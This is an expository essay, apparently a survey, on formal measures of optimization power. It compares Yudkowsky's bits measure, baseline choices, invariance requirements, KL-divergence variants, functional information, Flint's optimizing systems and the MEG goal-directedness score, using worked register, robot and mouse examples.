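Altair tries another comparison in *Draft: The optimization toolbox*. He runs the same system from many initial conditions, averages how far it moves up the ordering, and subtracts that average from the movement in the run being measured. For the ten-zeros machine, the result depends on what the initial conditions include. If only the register's contents vary, the machine gains about 10 bits from nearly every start, and any one run exceeds the average by about 0.01 bits. If the machine's own parts vary as well, most starts contain no working machine, and the working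 machine's run exceeds the average by nearly 10 bits.

People often choose a reference agent without noticing. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky observes that solutions that are obvious to a human don't seem to count for much, even if a chimpanzee or a snail could hardly find them. He thought this was one reason people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress. They were in effect using a human baseline, against which machines got no credit. His example of the chess computer Deep Blue shows that the baseline can also include earlier work. From the programmers' point of view, they did the work once, when they wrote the program, but the program has to search for good moves in every game.

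### Taking the system out of the world

Armstrong found a difficulty in the idea of the world without the system. Suppose a system S brings about X6, one of the eight equally likely states. Those states are equally likely only without S, and because they are complete states of the world, each includes the absence of S. With S present, X6 happens and the other seven are impossible. To say that S "could have" brought about X0, we have to match an X0 that contains S with the X0 that doesn't. But S may have changed a great deal, and it would have prevented the X0 that contains it.

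Armstrong concluded that we need some coarse-graining, a description that leaves out enough detail for the two worlds to count as the same. This is easy for the robot, because "tidy" describes the floor and leaves out the robot. It is much harder for something like a government, which is part of nearly everything people would want to rank.

The formula only requires an ordering that can compare a world containing S with worlds that don't; the worlds needn't be matched. This causes a problem if we use the system's own preferences as the ordering, as Yudkowsky does. A robot that cares above all about existing would rank every world with it above every world without it. The baseline probability of doing at least as well would then be zero, so the robot would score infinitely many bits merely by existing.

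Abram Demski's *Meaning & Agency* (2023) raises a related problem about beliefs. It starts from Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. To score the friend, we rank outcomes by how quickly the car arrives and compare the friend with a driver who turns at random. If there are ten intersections with three choices at each, and only one route works, the friend scores log₂ 3¹⁰, or about 15.8 bits.

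Demski objects that this baseline isn't what Yudkowsky believes. Yudkowsky can't predict each turn, but he expects the friend to reach the airport because the friend knows the way. If he is 98% sure they will arrive on time, an on-time arrival counts as only 0.03 bits of optimization. He gets the higher figure only by forgetting that the friend is a capable agent while remembering everything else, including the streets.

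Demski grants that it's often clear how to do this, but he doubts there is a general method. He suspects that any algorithm for it would contain an "agency detector", since we must identify the agent before we can selectively forget it. He therefore regards the measure as a sanity check on agents we have already found. This seriously limits Yudkowsky's first use of the score, as evidence that an optimizer is present. It matters much less to MacDermott, who built his robot and so already knows where it is.

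### The world or the observer

A different worry is that optimization power describes the ignorance of whoever computes it. Garrett Baker, in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, found it strange that learning how an agent works should make its results less optimized, or that writing an optimization algorithm should stop it from being one. He said that if you know everything, nothing will ever be an optimizer. *[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* gives the example of Elon Musk, whom many people would call a powerful optimizer, even though a good enough predictor wouldn't have been surprised that his companies, Tesla and SpaceX, succeeded.

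The same issue came up in 2008. Yudkowsky remarked that a program could play provably correct checkers, and that his critics' reasoning seemed to imply that checkers takes no optimization power. Tim Tyler objected that having a known, deterministic solution doesn't mean that producing it took no optimization. Yudkowsky agreed, and clarified under *Measuring Optimization Power* that he considered the solver the most powerful optimizer possible for that game.

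MacDermott used the robot example to answer Baker. The baseline is a fixed distribution over what happens without the robot, so nothing we learn about the robot changes it. Even if we read the robot's code and are certain that it will tidy the room, the robot still scores 11 bits. The defenders of Musk's score argued similarly that even if a predictor can foresee what Musk will do, he still has to do it.

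A second critic supported Baker, arguing that the world goes only one way and counterfactual worlds exist only in the mind, so the score still depends on somebody's beliefs. MacDermott proposed replacing imagined worlds with a controlled experiment, which would record what happens in the messy room with the robot, then set up the room again and record what happens without it.

The reply shows that knowing about the robot doesn't drive its score to zero, but the score still depends on what we know about the room. If we learn that a housemate was about to tidy it, the baseline probability of "tidy" approaches 1 and the robot's score approaches 0. The score rises if we learn instead that the housemate is abroad. If the world is deterministic and we know exactly what would happen to the room without the robot, the baseline probability is either 0 or 1, so the score is either infinite or 0.

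The experiment has the same limitation. If we could reset the room down to the last molecule, the trial without the robot would come out the same way each time. To get a frequency such as 1 in 2,048, the experimenter has to let something vary, such as the week or the household. The result is then a fact about the world that other people can check, but it depends on the range of rooms the experimenter chose.

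Filan wants to avoid this dependence by looking inside the system. He objects to defining an optimizer as something we can't usefully predict mechanically, because such definitions fail once we have its source code. When a commenter claimed that optimizers exist only in the mind of someone who doesn't understand them, he replied that he can understand and reproduce a standard algorithm for choosing among uncertain options, and it still looks to him like optimization. This is a good argument that being an optimizer is a mechanical fact, but the algorithm's code doesn't determine how many bits of optimization to attribute to it.

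The critic with the two buttons claimed that finding the default distribution is "the entire problem". A good measure should give more bits for getting a taco in a desert than in Berkeley, where it is easy. A default distribution does this if it gives tacos a lower probability in deserts. But to assign that lower probability, we must already know what makes tacos hard to get there, which is close to what we wanted to learn from the measure. The critic expected that a correct default exists and that it depends partly on the world and partly on the observer. Another participant hoped that Kolmogorov complexity, which is lower for an ice cube than for the same amount of liquid water, would provide a firmer basis.

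The objection seems overstated for tacos and tidy rooms. Someone can record how often a taco turns up near people in the desert who do nothing to get one, without any theory of why it is rare. Converting that frequency into bits adds only a little, but it is not circular. The objection is much more convincing for events that happen once. Nobody can observe how the car industry would have developed thousands of times without Musk, so two people who agree on everything Tesla did could reasonably disagree about whether to credit him with 5 bits or 50.

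## Which redescriptions should leave the score unchanged

Even after we choose a baseline to compare the optimizer with, we can describe the same situation in several ways. We could list a room's possible states as "tidy" and "untidy", or as "tidy", "untidy with the radio on" and "untidy with the radio off". A measure that counts outcomes gives "tidy" 1 bit on the first list and 1.58 bits on the second, so whoever writes the list has some control over the score.

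One response is to collect the changes that alter a description without altering anything real, and to require the score to ignore them. Four are relevant here:

- Splitting an outcome into several that the goal treats as equally good, and dividing its probability among them.
- Adding an outcome that can't occur, with or without the optimizer.
- Adding the same number to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number.
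- Replacing the utilities with any other numbers that put the outcomes in the same order.

It is debatable whether the score should stay the same when the utilities are replaced with any numbers that keep the states in the same order. The replacement is harmless if the goal is only a ranking of states. If the goal also covers gambles, the new numbers can change which gamble is better, as in Altair's example with five states, and they then describe a different goal.

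### Seven requirements

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* ended with its two writers, MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, still looking for a measure they liked. Later in 2023 they drew up a list of requirements and asked whether anything could meet them all. Their score depends on the baseline distribution p, the distribution q of outcomes once the optimizer has acted, and a utility function u. They wanted the following:

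1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities make only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
3. Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change it either.
4. The score is zero if expected utility is the same under q as under p.
5. A result with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. A process that acts like A with probability λ, and otherwise like B, scores λ times A's score plus 1 − λ times B's.
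7. The measure is interesting and not weird.

The aim was to measure how strongly something optimizes a utility function without first picking a zero point and a unit. The rule about mixtures comes from an analogy with Claude Shannon's information theory, where the entropy of a source is the average information content of its outputs. If the rule holds, we can score single outcomes and average the scores.

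The formal requirements don't mention impossible outcomes. The "not weird" requirement covers them, and the two writers added it because an impossible outcome had caused trouble in their first post. By "interesting" they meant that the measure should offer insights that are hard to get directly from utility functions, just as information offers insights that are hard to get directly from probabilities.

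One reader questioned whether higher expected utility should always mean a higher score. Suppose you only want money, and a menial job pays better than robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. It isn't obvious that the robbery takes less optimization power. The reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimization, and a robbery that pays badly isn't very useful. This seems a fair choice, but it means the score doesn't measure how hard something was to bring about. Yudkowsky's formula has the same limitation, since it can't give the robbery more bits than the better-paid job.

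### What the formal requirements leave

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel found that the six formal requirements leave very little room. Any score that meets them has the form

score = c × (E_q[u] − E_p[u])

where E_q[u] is the expected utility with the optimizer and E_p[u] is the expected utility under the baseline. The positive number c can depend on the baseline and the utility function, but not on what the optimizer did. In other words, the score is the gain in expected utility, expressed in some unit.

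Because a mixture scores the average of its parts, the score of an uncertain result is the average of v(x), the score of each outcome x. Higher expected utility must mean a higher score, so averages of v rank all gambles exactly as averages of u do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem on expected utility implies that two scales that rank all gambles the same way differ only in their zero point and unit, so v is u, shifted and rescaled. A process that changes nothing must score zero, so v must average zero under the baseline. This fixes the zero point and leaves only the unit free.

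One suggested unit is the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. But if the goal ranks those outcomes the other way round, the difference is negative and gains count as losses. Dividing by the utility gap between the best and worst outcomes avoids this.

The result also has a gap, which we can close by excluding utility functions that are indifferent between all outcomes. If we allow them, no measure meets all six requirements. We can shrink any utility function toward indifference by multiplying it by smaller and smaller positive numbers, and its score must not change. But the score at indifference must be zero, so continuity would force every score to be zero.

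For a fixed goal and baseline, a score of this form ranks actions exactly as expected utility does, and differences between scores are proportional to differences in expected utility. It can add information only when we compare different goals or baselines, and those comparisons depend on how we choose c. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel considered the result moderately strong evidence that no interesting measure meets the other six requirements, but acknowledged that a cleverly chosen c might still produce one.

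A commenter on Altair's *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) proposed a good candidate, which divides the gain by the standard deviation of the expected utilities of the agent's options. We can instead use the standard deviation of the utilities of outcomes under the baseline. For eight equally likely states with utilities from 0 to 7, the average is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 2.29, so reaching X7 scores 1.53 and X6 scores 1.09.

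Adding a ninth state with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of occurring doesn't affect this score, because the standard deviation weights each state by its probability. If we divided by the utility gap between the best and worst states instead, the same addition would cut X7's score from 0.5 to about 0.0035. The six requirements allow both measures, so a measure can meet them whether or not this kind of padding changes its scores.

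Scores measured in standard deviations also don't add across independent spaces. If we reach the best state in each of two independent eight-state spaces, each scores 1.53, but the score for their summed utilities is 2.16 rather than 3.06. Bits of optimization power would add, giving 3 for each space and 6 for a target that required the best state in both. Shannon made this kind of addition a requirement for information. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel suggested it as a next step for optimization but hadn't worked out how to formulate it.

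### Using only the ranking

*Measuring Optimization Power* lets us count states or measure them in some other way. If we count them, splitting an outcome into several or including impossible outcomes can change the score. Using a baseline probability distribution instead avoids both problems, because impossible outcomes have zero probability and the parts of a split outcome have the same total probability as the whole. With either method, the score stays the same under any change to the utilities that preserves their order.

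However, Yudkowsky's measure fails several of the formal requirements. If we rank the eight states without ties and leave them unchanged, the average score is about 1.09 bits, although nothing has improved. The score can also change abruptly. X7 earns 3 bits if it is even slightly better than X6, but only 2 bits if the two are tied.

It can also give a higher score to the process with the lower expected utility. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. A process that always produces the middle one has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A process that produces the best half the time and the worst half the time has an expected utility of 2 but averages 0.79 bits.

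*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* helps explain why by comparing two agents. One reaches the best state half the time and the third-best otherwise, while the other reaches either the second-best or the fourth-best. The paper argues that a ranking of the states alone can't tell us which agent does better in expectation. This is true if the second agent reaches the second-best state more than half the time. Otherwise, the first agent is at least as likely to clear every threshold, so the ranking is enough. When the ranking isn't enough, taking an average requires assigning numbers to the states, and Yudkowsky's measure gets these from the baseline. Maximizing the average of its bits amounts to maximizing an expected value in which improbable outcomes count for more.

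### Weighting outcomes by utility

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to make the score depend on the size of utility differences. Its variant scores an outcome by the target's share of the baseline expected utility, with utilities measured from the worst outcome:

score(x) = −log₂ [ Σ_{y ⪰ x} p(y)(u(y) − u_min) / Σ_y p(y)(u(y) − u_min) ]

The numerator sums over outcomes at least as good as x, and the denominator sums over all outcomes. Shifting or rescaling the utilities does not change the score, because the formula uses only ratios of utility differences.

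The variant fails on its motivating case, in which the second best of three outcomes should score more if it is nearly as good as the best. The worst outcome always contributes zero, so the top two account for all the expected utility, and the second best scores 0 bits whatever its utility is. The best outcome's score is also strange. If the three outcomes are equally likely and have utilities of 0, 9 and 10, reaching the best scores 0.93 bits. If the utilities are 0, 1 and 10, reaching the best scores only 0.14 bits, even though it is much further ahead of the second best.

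In the earlier example with eight states, one impossible and extremely bad outcome raised the score, although MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel worried that such an outcome could push it toward zero. This holds in general. As the impossible outcome gets worse, every real outcome ends up with roughly the same huge utility, so the target's share of expected utility approaches its share of probability. The weighting by utility therefore disappears, and the score approaches Yudkowsky's, which is never lower than the variant's original score.

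### Utility as code length

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), by AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, connects utility with bits in another way. An efficient code uses short strings for outcomes that a model treats as probable and long strings for improbable ones. We can turn a utility function into such a model by giving each outcome x a probability proportional to 2^u(x), where u(x) is its utility, so that better outcomes have shorter codes. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing the average length of the code needed to describe the world.

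For example, someone who wants a house can use a model in which houses are likely. A pile of lumber takes many bits to describe under that model, and building the house shortens the description. The model is deliberately inaccurate because it describes the world the builder wants.

Counting bits of optimization this way gives a number that depends on the unit of utility. With utilities from 0 to 7, moving from X0 to X7 shortens the code by 7 bits. If we double all the utilities, the same move saves 14. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* showed that this happens in general, because the number of bits saved is the gain in expected utility. Wentworth's post already notes that each utility function has a family of models, one for each choice of unit. This doesn't affect the equivalence, which was meant to give utility functions a meaning in information theory, but it prevents us from using the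 number of bits saved as a measure of optimization.

A later measure avoids the problem by fitting the unit of utility to the behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better a utility function predicts a system's choices than the assumption that it chooses at random. In their example, a mouse can move toward some cheese or away from it, and the utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. They predict its choices with a formula that makes better options exponentially more likely. The formula multiplies the utilities by a "rationality parameter", which they set to whatever value predicts the mouse best. Doubling the utilities halves the best parameter and leaves the prediction unchanged. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time therefore scores 0.19 in natural-logarithm units, or about 0.28 bits, with either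 set of utilities. Without this fitting, a mouse that always went to the cheese would score higher with the doubled utilities.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by a negative number also leaves the score unchanged. A mouse that reliably avoids the cheese therefore scores as high as one that reliably gets it. They argue that consistently bad performance is also unlikely to be an accident, and they describe how to add a sign to the score for anyone who disagrees.

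The same issue of units arises in a definition from Dovetail. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) treats optimizing power as an input, k, and sets rules for how an optimizer uses it. At k = 0, the optimizer leaves the baseline unchanged. As k rises, the expected value of its target never falls, and as k goes to infinity, that value approaches the highest possible and probability concentrates on the best states. These rules don't fix a scale for k, because an optimizer that satisfies them still does if k is replaced by k². In the paper's main example, the probability of each state is proportional to p(x)e^(k·g(x)), where g is the target value function, so doubling g has the same effect as doubling k. One of the paper's three models of the world deals with this by choosing a single standard version of each value function.

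### Rates of improvement

In 2012, Altair wanted a measure of optimization power that had the same sign as the change in expected utility. He also wanted constant power to make expected utility grow exponentially, because optimizers can use their gains to improve themselves. If power is simply the rate of change of expected utility, constant power gives only linear growth. Dividing that rate by expected utility gives exponential growth, but the score is then positive when expected utility is negative and falling. He therefore tentatively suggested dividing by the absolute value of expected utility.

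This ratio doesn't depend on the unit of utility, but does depend on the zero point. If expected utility is 10 and rises by 1 per hour, the score is 0.1 per hour. If we add 90 to every utility, the score drops to 0.01 per hour, though the preferences are the same. If we subtract amounts closer and closer to 10, the score grows without limit.

Altair replied that utility might have a natural zero after all. An optimizer with no resources can't do anything, so having none could count as zero utility. A commenter objected that this confuses how good the present state is with the resources for improving future states. The objection seems right, since someone could use up all their resources reaching an outcome they value highly. Another commenter thought the plain rate of change was fine and saw no reason why constant power should produce exponential growth. *What is optimization power, formally?*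 later called Altair's attempt promising but inconclusive.

### The least disturbance needed

Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, suggested dropping the rule about mixtures. He starts from a measure of disturbance, which is how far a process moves the world from its baseline, for better or worse. Optimization is then the smallest disturbance that could have achieved a result at least as good. Suppose a machine sets the first ten bits of the 20-bit register to zero and writes 1011001110 in the rest. It disturbs the register by 20 bits, but if the goal is only "starts with ten zeros", 10 bits of disturbance would have been enough, so it scores 10 bits.

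MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measured disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions:

D(r‖p) = Σ r(x) log₂ (r(x)/p(x))

The order matters because D(r‖p) generally differs from D(p‖r). The measure minimizes D(p‖r), where p is the baseline and r ranges over all distributions with at least the achieved expected utility. If X7 is certain, no other distribution does as well, and D(p‖r) is infinite because r gives zero probability to states that the baseline allows. So X7 scores infinitely many bits, while X6 scores only about 1.1. Adding an impossible outcome can also change the score greatly. If we add a state with a utility of 1,000 and no chance of occurring, r can match X7's utility by giving that state a tiny probability and otherwise staying close to p. X7's score then falls from infinity to at most 0.005 bits.

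Both problems disappear if we minimize D(r‖p) instead. X7 then scores −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits, the same as under Yudkowsky's formula, and X6 scores about 1. The wonderful state has no effect, because giving it any probability would make the divergence infinite. The distribution that achieves a given expected utility with the smallest divergence is also the one Cross and colleagues use in their main example, for some value of k. Changing the unit of utility changes k but not the distribution or its score.

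We should reverse the divergence only for gains. For losses, the published version measures the least disturbance needed to get back to a result as good as the baseline, and it gives a sensible −1 bit when X0 is certain. Reversing the divergence here would make the loss infinite. However, padding can still shrink losses under the published version. If we add the wonderful state, r can match the baseline's expected utility by giving that state a probability of only 0.0035, and the loss for a certain X0 falls from 1 bit to about 0.005 bits.

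With the corrected measure, an unreliable process scores less than the average of its individual runs. MacDermott's tidying robot scores 11 bits if it always succeeds against a baseline of 1 in 2,048. If it succeeds half the time, it scores about 4.5 bits, rather than the average of 5.5, because it leaves us uncertain about the state of the room. This seems reasonable for a measure of control, but it means that we can't score a single run without knowing how the robot usually behaves. The corrected measure is also still discontinuous, because the score for a process that always produces X7 drops from 3 bits to 2 when X6 becomes equally good.

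### The measures compared

| Measure | Split an outcome | Add an impossible outcome | Shift or rescale utility | Change utility but keep the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of states | Changes | Changes | Same | Same |
| Baseline probability | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Share of expected utility | Same | Changes if it is the new worst | Same | Changes |
| Bits saved in coding | Same | Same | Changes with the unit | Changes |
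| Gain divided by the size of expected utility | Same | Same | Changes with the zero point | Changes |
| Gain in standard deviations | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| Least disturbance, as published | Same | Changes if it is very good | Same | Changes |
| Least disturbance, reversed for gains | Same | Same for gains; losses change if it is very good | Same | Changes, unless the best outcome is certain |

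Yudkowsky's measure with a baseline passes every test in the table, yet it gives 20 bits to a random register if we read the register's output and then rank that output first. The tests don't cover this case because each one changes only the description of a goal, and ranking a different string first changes the goal itself.

Requiring a score of zero when expected utility is unchanged gives some protection against choosing the goal to fit the result. A random register has the same output distribution as its baseline, so its expected utility is unchanged for every goal, including any we invent after seeing the output. But we have to know how the register behaves over many runs. If we see one output and treat it as certain, the score returns to 20 bits. The protection also fails for a broken register permanently stuck at 01101000111010110010. Compared with a working register that would hold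 random digits, it scores 20 bits, or about 1,024 standard deviations, for the goal of producing that string.

Another natural requirement, that the score shouldn't depend on what we call the states, makes matters worse. All the register's states are equally likely under the baseline, so we can swap the names of "all zeros" and the stuck register's string without changing any probabilities. A measure that doesn't depend on names must then give the stuck register as many bits for its string as it gives a machine that was built to write zeros and does so. To distinguish the two, the measure must depend on some property of the strings themselves, such as how long a description each one needs.

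## Fixing the target in advance or reading it off behaviour

If the measurer's choice of target causes the trouble, we can remove that choice by fixing the target before the result is in or by inferring it from how the system behaves. The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason we need some such limit in the first comment under *Optimization*, from 2008. He wrote that unless we begin with a narrow enough range of plausible preferences, we might explain any behaviour as the optimization of some preferences. He found it interesting that this doesn't seem to be much of a problem in practice.

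Yudkowsky replied that we should believe a system is optimizing when our beliefs about its preferences predict outcomes before they happen, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. Suppose a register comes out as 01101000111010110010 and someone says it was aiming for that string. If the claim is only about that run, it predicts nothing. If it means that the register will produce the same string next time, we can test it by running the register again, and if the register fills at random, the new string will almost certainly be different.

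Hanson's worry still applies in a weaker form, because many goals can fit the same record but imply different future behaviour. After twenty runs that all begin with ten zeros, "ten zeros" fits perfectly, but so does "ten zeros until Friday, then ten ones". Waiting until Saturday settles that case, but other goals always remain that switch on a later date, so we need some reason to prefer goals that stay the same. Another commenter's reason was that most things we find it useful to call optimizers have preferences that stay stable for longer than we watch them, and that members of the same class, such as humans, often have similar preferences. The commenter thought that expecting this stability would be enough even for aliens or evolution. Someone else warned that our idea of what an intelligent being should prefer comes from our own preferences. Anyone who restricts the possible goals of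 an alien or artificial mind therefore has to justify the restriction.

### Naming the target before the run

The simplest safeguard is to write down the ordering before the run, which keeps the probability of scoring at least k bits by chance to at most 2⁻ᵏ. The worst outcome that would score at least k bits has a target with a baseline probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ, because that is what a score of k bits means. Every other outcome that would score at least k bits ranks at least as high, so it belongs to the same target. The chance of getting any of these outcomes is therefore at most 2⁻ᵏ.

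This bound applies to one ordering and one run. Someone who declares m targets and reports the best score has a probability of up to m/2ᵏ of reaching k bits by chance. If they declare all 1,024 targets of the form "starts with these ten digits", a 10-bit score is certain. If they declare only one of those targets but run a random register 1,024 times, they have a 63% chance of getting at least one 10-bit result.

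Adding up scores over many runs can also mislead. If we rank all the states beforehand, a random register scores about 1.44 bits per run on average, so its total over 100 runs is about 144 bits. That total is ordinary for a random register, not a one-in-2¹⁴⁴ event. It misleads because we declared a ranking of single runs and then used it to score a series. If we also declare beforehand that we will rank series by their totals, about half of all random series do at least as well as this one, so it scores about 1 bit.

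Declaring the target in advance stops us from choosing one to fit a lucky result, but we can still declare the wrong target. If we declare "starts with ten zeros", a machine whose output reliably starts with 1011001110 scores nothing. And someone who already knows that a register is stuck at a particular string can declare that string and score 20 bits on every run.

Sometimes the target comes from a rule that none of the participants wrote. *Optimization* uses the example of a game against Deep Blue, in which it is much easier to predict that the computer will win than to predict its moves or the final position. The rules of chess settled which positions count as wins long before the game. Yudkowsky also imagines finding alien machinery whose cables are flexible superconductors that work at high temperatures. We could recognize an amazingly good solution to the problem of carrying electricity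 without knowing what the aliens used it for. Here the target comes from what nearly any builder of large electrical machines would need. This seems a reasonable substitute for a declared target, though it works only for goals that many different minds would share.

### Functions in biology

Biologists use the same formula to measure how rare a working molecule is. Robert Hazen, Patrick Griffin, James Carothers and Jack Szostak, in *Functional information and the emergence of biocomplexity* (2007), define the functional information of a system as

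I(Eₓ) = −log₂ F(Eₓ)

Here x is a function, such as binding to a certain molecule, Eₓ is how well a configuration performs it, and F(Eₓ) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform it at least that well. Functional information is optimization power with a uniform baseline and configurations ordered by how well they perform the function. If one in a trillion random RNA strands binds at least as tightly as a given strand, the given strand has about 40 bits of functional information.

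In laboratory experiments, the function can work as a declared target. Researchers can fix a small molecule to a solid surface, wash a mixture of random RNA strands over it and keep the ones that stick. They choose the target, binding to that molecule, when they set up the experiment, before anyone knows which strands will succeed.

It is less clear who chooses the function outside the laboratory. According to *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, the function may be broad, such as a state's stability relative to others, or narrow, such as how efficiently an enzyme drives one reaction. The degree of function might be how much an enzyme speeds up a reaction or, for dunes formed by fluid flowing over sand, the smallest disturbance that would destroy them. An enzyme that is very fast but falls apart easily could therefore have many bits of functional information for speed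 and almost none for stability.

The dispute is over whether this makes the quantity subjective. The paper proposes functional information as the measurable quantity for evolving systems, as mass, energy and force are for other natural laws. A critic can object that an enzyme's functional information changes when we ask about a different function, while its mass does not. A defender can reply that the number is objective once we have stated the function, and that natural selection often determines which function matters. A bacterium whose enzyme is too slow leaves fewer descendants, whatever biologists are interested in. The reply is convincing where we can identify the selection pressure independently. If we infer the pressure from the features of whatever survived, we are again choosing the target after seeing the result.

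### Learning the target from earlier runs

When nobody can declare a target, we can infer one from part of the evidence. *Optimization* suggests inferring a mind's preferences this way, then using them to infer its power, and then using both to predict future outcomes. The score should come from runs that weren't used to choose the target.

If we watch ten runs of the ten-zeros machine and note which digits never change, we can take "starts with ten zeros" as the target. Every later run hits it and scores 10 bits. There is about a 2% chance that one of the random digits also stayed the same during the first ten runs. Our target would then be too narrow, and we would discover the error because later runs would miss the target about half the time.

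With the same method, we can tell that a random register isn't optimizing. If we set the target as the ten strings from its first ten runs, those runs appear to show 16.7 bits of optimization. But the next run has only about a 1 in 105,000 chance of hitting that target. The method no longer works if we adjust the target after every miss and count the old runs again.

We still have to decide what kinds of target to consider. If we consider only targets of the form "at least this many zeros", the narrowest one that fits the ten-zeros machine is "at least ten zeros", because its last ten digits may all be ones. About 59% of all states meet that condition, so the machine scores 0.77 bits on later runs, compared with 10 bits under the other method. The machine hits both targets on every later run, so the difference comes entirely from the kinds of target we considered.

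Real preferences can also be harder to fit than a list of digits. Yudkowsky mentions populations in which gene variant A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A. No ranking of the three variants fits this, so he says we can't interpret the process as optimization while it goes round the cycle. A commenter pointed out that apparent cycles may come from consistent preferences. A prisoner whose jailer offers food, water or a good book every few hours won't pick the same thing each time, because each is worth less to someone who has just had it. If the states include how hungry the prisoner is, the choices become consistent. But describing the states richly enough to include the entire history brings back Hanson's problem, because we can then make any sequence of choices consistent by ranking the actual history first.

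### Targets that a system returns to

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint, another alignment researcher, proposed a way to read the target off a system's physical behaviour. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of configurations, the target, from anywhere in a much larger set called the basin of attraction. It must keep doing so despite disturbances along the way. The definition doesn't require us to attribute preferences to the system or to divide it into an optimizer and the thing it optimizes.

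This definition handles the random register well. If the register happens to contain 01101000111010110010 and we flip a digit, the digit stays flipped, so the string isn't a target, however improbable it was. But a stuck register returns to the string after any change we make. All 1,048,576 states then lead to that one, and the string counts as a target just as "all zeros" does for a machine built to write zeros.

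A ball in a bowl also counts as an optimizing system, because it settles at the bottom wherever in the bowl we release it, even if we nudge it on its way down. The definition is consistent in including the ball, though some readers may find this too generous.

We can convert this into bits by comparing the size of the target with the size of the basin. If the bowl is 20 centimetres across and the ball comes to rest within a particular square centimetre, the target is about 1/314 of the basin, or 8.3 bits. For a particular square millimetre, it is 14.9 bits. Both figures assume that the ball is equally likely to start anywhere in the bowl, which is again a choice of baseline.

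The result depends even more on which variables we track. The target is small if we track only the ball's position and speed. Suppose we instead track every molecule of the ball, the bowl and the air around them, and nothing else affects them. In classical mechanics, a set of possible states keeps the same total volume as it evolves, so a large basin can't flow into a smaller target, and the ball in the bowl isn't an optimizing system under this description. As friction slows the ball, it warms the molecules, which can then be in more states, and this makes up for the ball's narrower range of positions.

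Filan's bottle cap fails Flint's test for what seems like the right reason. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but if we unscrew it and pour the water onto the table, the water doesn't go back. The bottle and its cap preserve a state but don't move toward it from a wide range of others. The cap got credit for keeping the water in when we compared the bottle with an uncapped one, but it gets none under Flint's definition, which depends on what happens after the water gets out.

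The verdict can change if we choose other variables or disturbances. Some drinking bottles have a spring-loaded valve that shuts itself when we let go. Such a bottle passes if we track whether the valve is open and disturb it by pressing the valve, but it fails if we track where the water is and spill it. No system recovers from every disturbance. A robot that tidies a room will put back a cushion that we throw on the floor, but it won't tidy anything after we cut its power cable. We have to say which disturbances count before we can say how wide the basin is, and somebody who wants a particular answer can choose the disturbances to get it.

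### Goals that predict choices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. MacDermott and colleagues turned this idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Their example of a mouse and some cheese has already shown that the number doesn't depend on the unit of utility. The full formula also shows what happens when we don't know the goal. With slightly simplified notation, it is

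MEG_U(π) = max_{π′ ∈ Π_U} E_π [ Σ_t ( log π′(a_t | s_t) − log(1/n_t) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. At step t, the system is in situation s_t and takes action a_t, one of n_t available actions. Π_U is a set of model policies built from a utility function U. For each attainable level of expected utility, it contains the most random policy that achieves that level. The set therefore includes models of both incompetent and competent agents, with as few assumptions as possible about them beyond how well they do.

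The formula compares a model's prediction with a random guess at each step, adds up the differences, averages over what the system does, and keeps the model with the highest total. A system that chooses uniformly at random scores zero for every utility function. A system whose policy is the only optimal one scores the maximum. For a single choice between two directions, the maximum is log 2, which is 0.69 in natural-logarithm units or 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that the score is zero if the system can't affect the utility, so a mouse scores zero for the goal of making the laws of physics hold.

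If we don't know the utility function, we choose a class of candidates and take the highest score that any of them gives. A larger class can never lower the score, because every candidate in the smaller class is still available. We can see the effect on the register by treating its contents as a single choice among 1,048,576 strings and measuring in bits:

| Utility functions allowed | Random register | First ten zeros, rest random | Stuck at 01101000111010110010 | All zeros |
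|---|---|---|---|---|
| "More zeros are better" | 0 | 3.8 | 0 | 20 |
| Any function of the number of zeros | 0 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Any function of the whole string | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

The random register scores zero with every class. The stuck register's string happens to contain ten zeros and ten ones, so "more zeros are better" doesn't help predict it. "Exactly ten zeros is best" helps a little, and "this exact string is best" predicts it perfectly. With the largest class, the stuck register scores as high as the machine that writes zeros.

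The paper acknowledges that, with an expressive enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. If a utility function awards one unit whenever the system does what it in fact does in that situation, the system's policy becomes the only optimal one. This works only if the utility function can refer to the situation as well as the action. For example, a mouse that always gets the cheese goes left half the time and right half the time, depending on where the cheese is. No utility function that depends on direction alone can predict its movements better than chance, so its score for direction alone is zero.

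MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trivial result by letting us exclude the system's actions from the variables the utility function can refer to. For example, we could ask how well any goal about the cheese predicts what the mouse does. We then have effectively only three goals to consider: getting the cheese, avoiding it, and not caring about it. They mention penalizing complex utility functions as an alternative.

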